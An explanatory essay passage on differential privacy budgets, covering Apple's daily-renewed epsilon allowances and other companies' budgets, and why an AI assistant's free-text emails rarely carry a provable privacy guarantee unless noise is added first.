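A privacy budget limits total privacy loss only if nobody refills it. Apple began using differential privacy in 2016 to collect data from users who agreed to share it. Each device adds noise to the data before sending it, so users do not have to trust Apple with the exact data. Apple did not publish its budget, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out from the software (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

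Each item a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2. Across the four features Apple had announced, the system allowed a privacy loss of up to 16 a day. It added a new allowance every day, with no limit on the lifetime total.

| Time since the user agreed to share data | Maximum total loss at 16 a day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 |
| 30 days | 480 |
| 1 year | 5,840 |

One of the features did not yet work on Macs, so the real maximum there was 6 a day, or 2,190 a year. Unused allowance also carried over. A user who typed no emoji for 20 days built up an allowance of 20, and the device could then send ten emoji records in one day, although the daily allowance was one. Tang and colleagues twice saw the available budget jump for reasons they could not explain.

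Renewing a privacy budget daily is easier to defend if the aim is to protect what a person did on one particular day. For a habit, the losses add up, because information already collected doesn't wear off as insulin does. Someone who uses the same unusual emoji every day for 100 days, at ε = 1 each day, has a total privacy loss of up to 100, which is too high to promise any useful protection.

Apple later published a white paper with more details, but the digital rights group Access Now notes that it did not refute the finding that the privacy loss is unbounded in the long run. The privacy blogger Ted, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, converts Apple's published settings into an ε per user per day, which ranges from 2 for health data to 16 for new words. For somebody who uses every listed feature, the total is 54 a day. Apple also removes identifiers and does not try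 to link reports to users, so in practice an observer would find it hard to combine a year of one person's reports. But that protection depends on trusting Apple, which adding noise on the device was supposed to make unnecessary.

Renewal is common elsewhere too. According to Ted's list, Google's reports on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic allowed ε = 2.64 per user per day. LinkedIn lets marketers query data about its members under a cap of ε = 34.9 per analyst per month, so two analysts who share their answers have twice the budget. A single release doesn't need a renewed budget. Microsoft's dataset on US broadband coverage, for example, used ε = 0.2 per user in total. A service that keeps collecting data about the same people must eventually renew its budget or stop collecting.

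Outsiders often cannot check which limits apply. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies use a wider range of ε values than academic researchers do and disclose too little about them. Apple's *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes how the company studies use of its newer AI features but gives neither an ε nor a lifetime total.

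### Why free text rarely qualifies

A privacy filter adds up a proven ε for every release, but an agent's ordinary emails have no proven ε. Suppose the scheduling assistant mentions the confidential interview in 30% of its emails when the interview is in the calendar, and never otherwise. The probability on the right-hand side of the definition above is then zero, so no value of ε satisfies the inequality unless δ, the failure allowance, is at least 0.3, which is too large to provide any protection.

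Noise would also make many of the answers too unreliable. A hospital's count can be off by ten and still be useful, but an assistant has to tell a colleague whether one person is free at one time. The standard way to answer such a yes-or-no question privately is to give the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the assistant would be right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Even with ε = 2, it would be wrong about 12% of the time.

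The unit of protection can be wrong as well. The theorem compares databases that differ in one entry, but an interview may appear in five: a calendar entry, three emails and a travel booking. If a query has an ε of 0.1 per entry, its loss for all five combined can reach 0.5. Every output also has to pass through the filter, because a budget on database queries doesn't limit what the agent reveals from an email account it can read directly.

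Apple reports that its method for finding popular short prompts does not work for longer sentences or whole emails. For those, it writes artificial emails and sends numerical summaries of them to users' devices. Each device compares the summaries with some of its user's recent emails and reports which summary is closest, with differential privacy protecting the choice. Apple has replaced open-ended text with a choice from a fixed list, and it can add noise to that choice.

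An agent can use differential privacy in a similar way if noise is added to the data before the agent writes about it. Rogers and colleagues restate the post-processing theorem, which says that anything computed from a differentially private result is just as private as the result. Suppose a company's agent may ask a salary database 100 questions through a filter, but cannot open the employees' records. Once it has the noisy answers, it can write any number of reports and emails about them without further loss of privacy, and nobody has to monitor its wording. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can also read an unprotected copy of the salaries.
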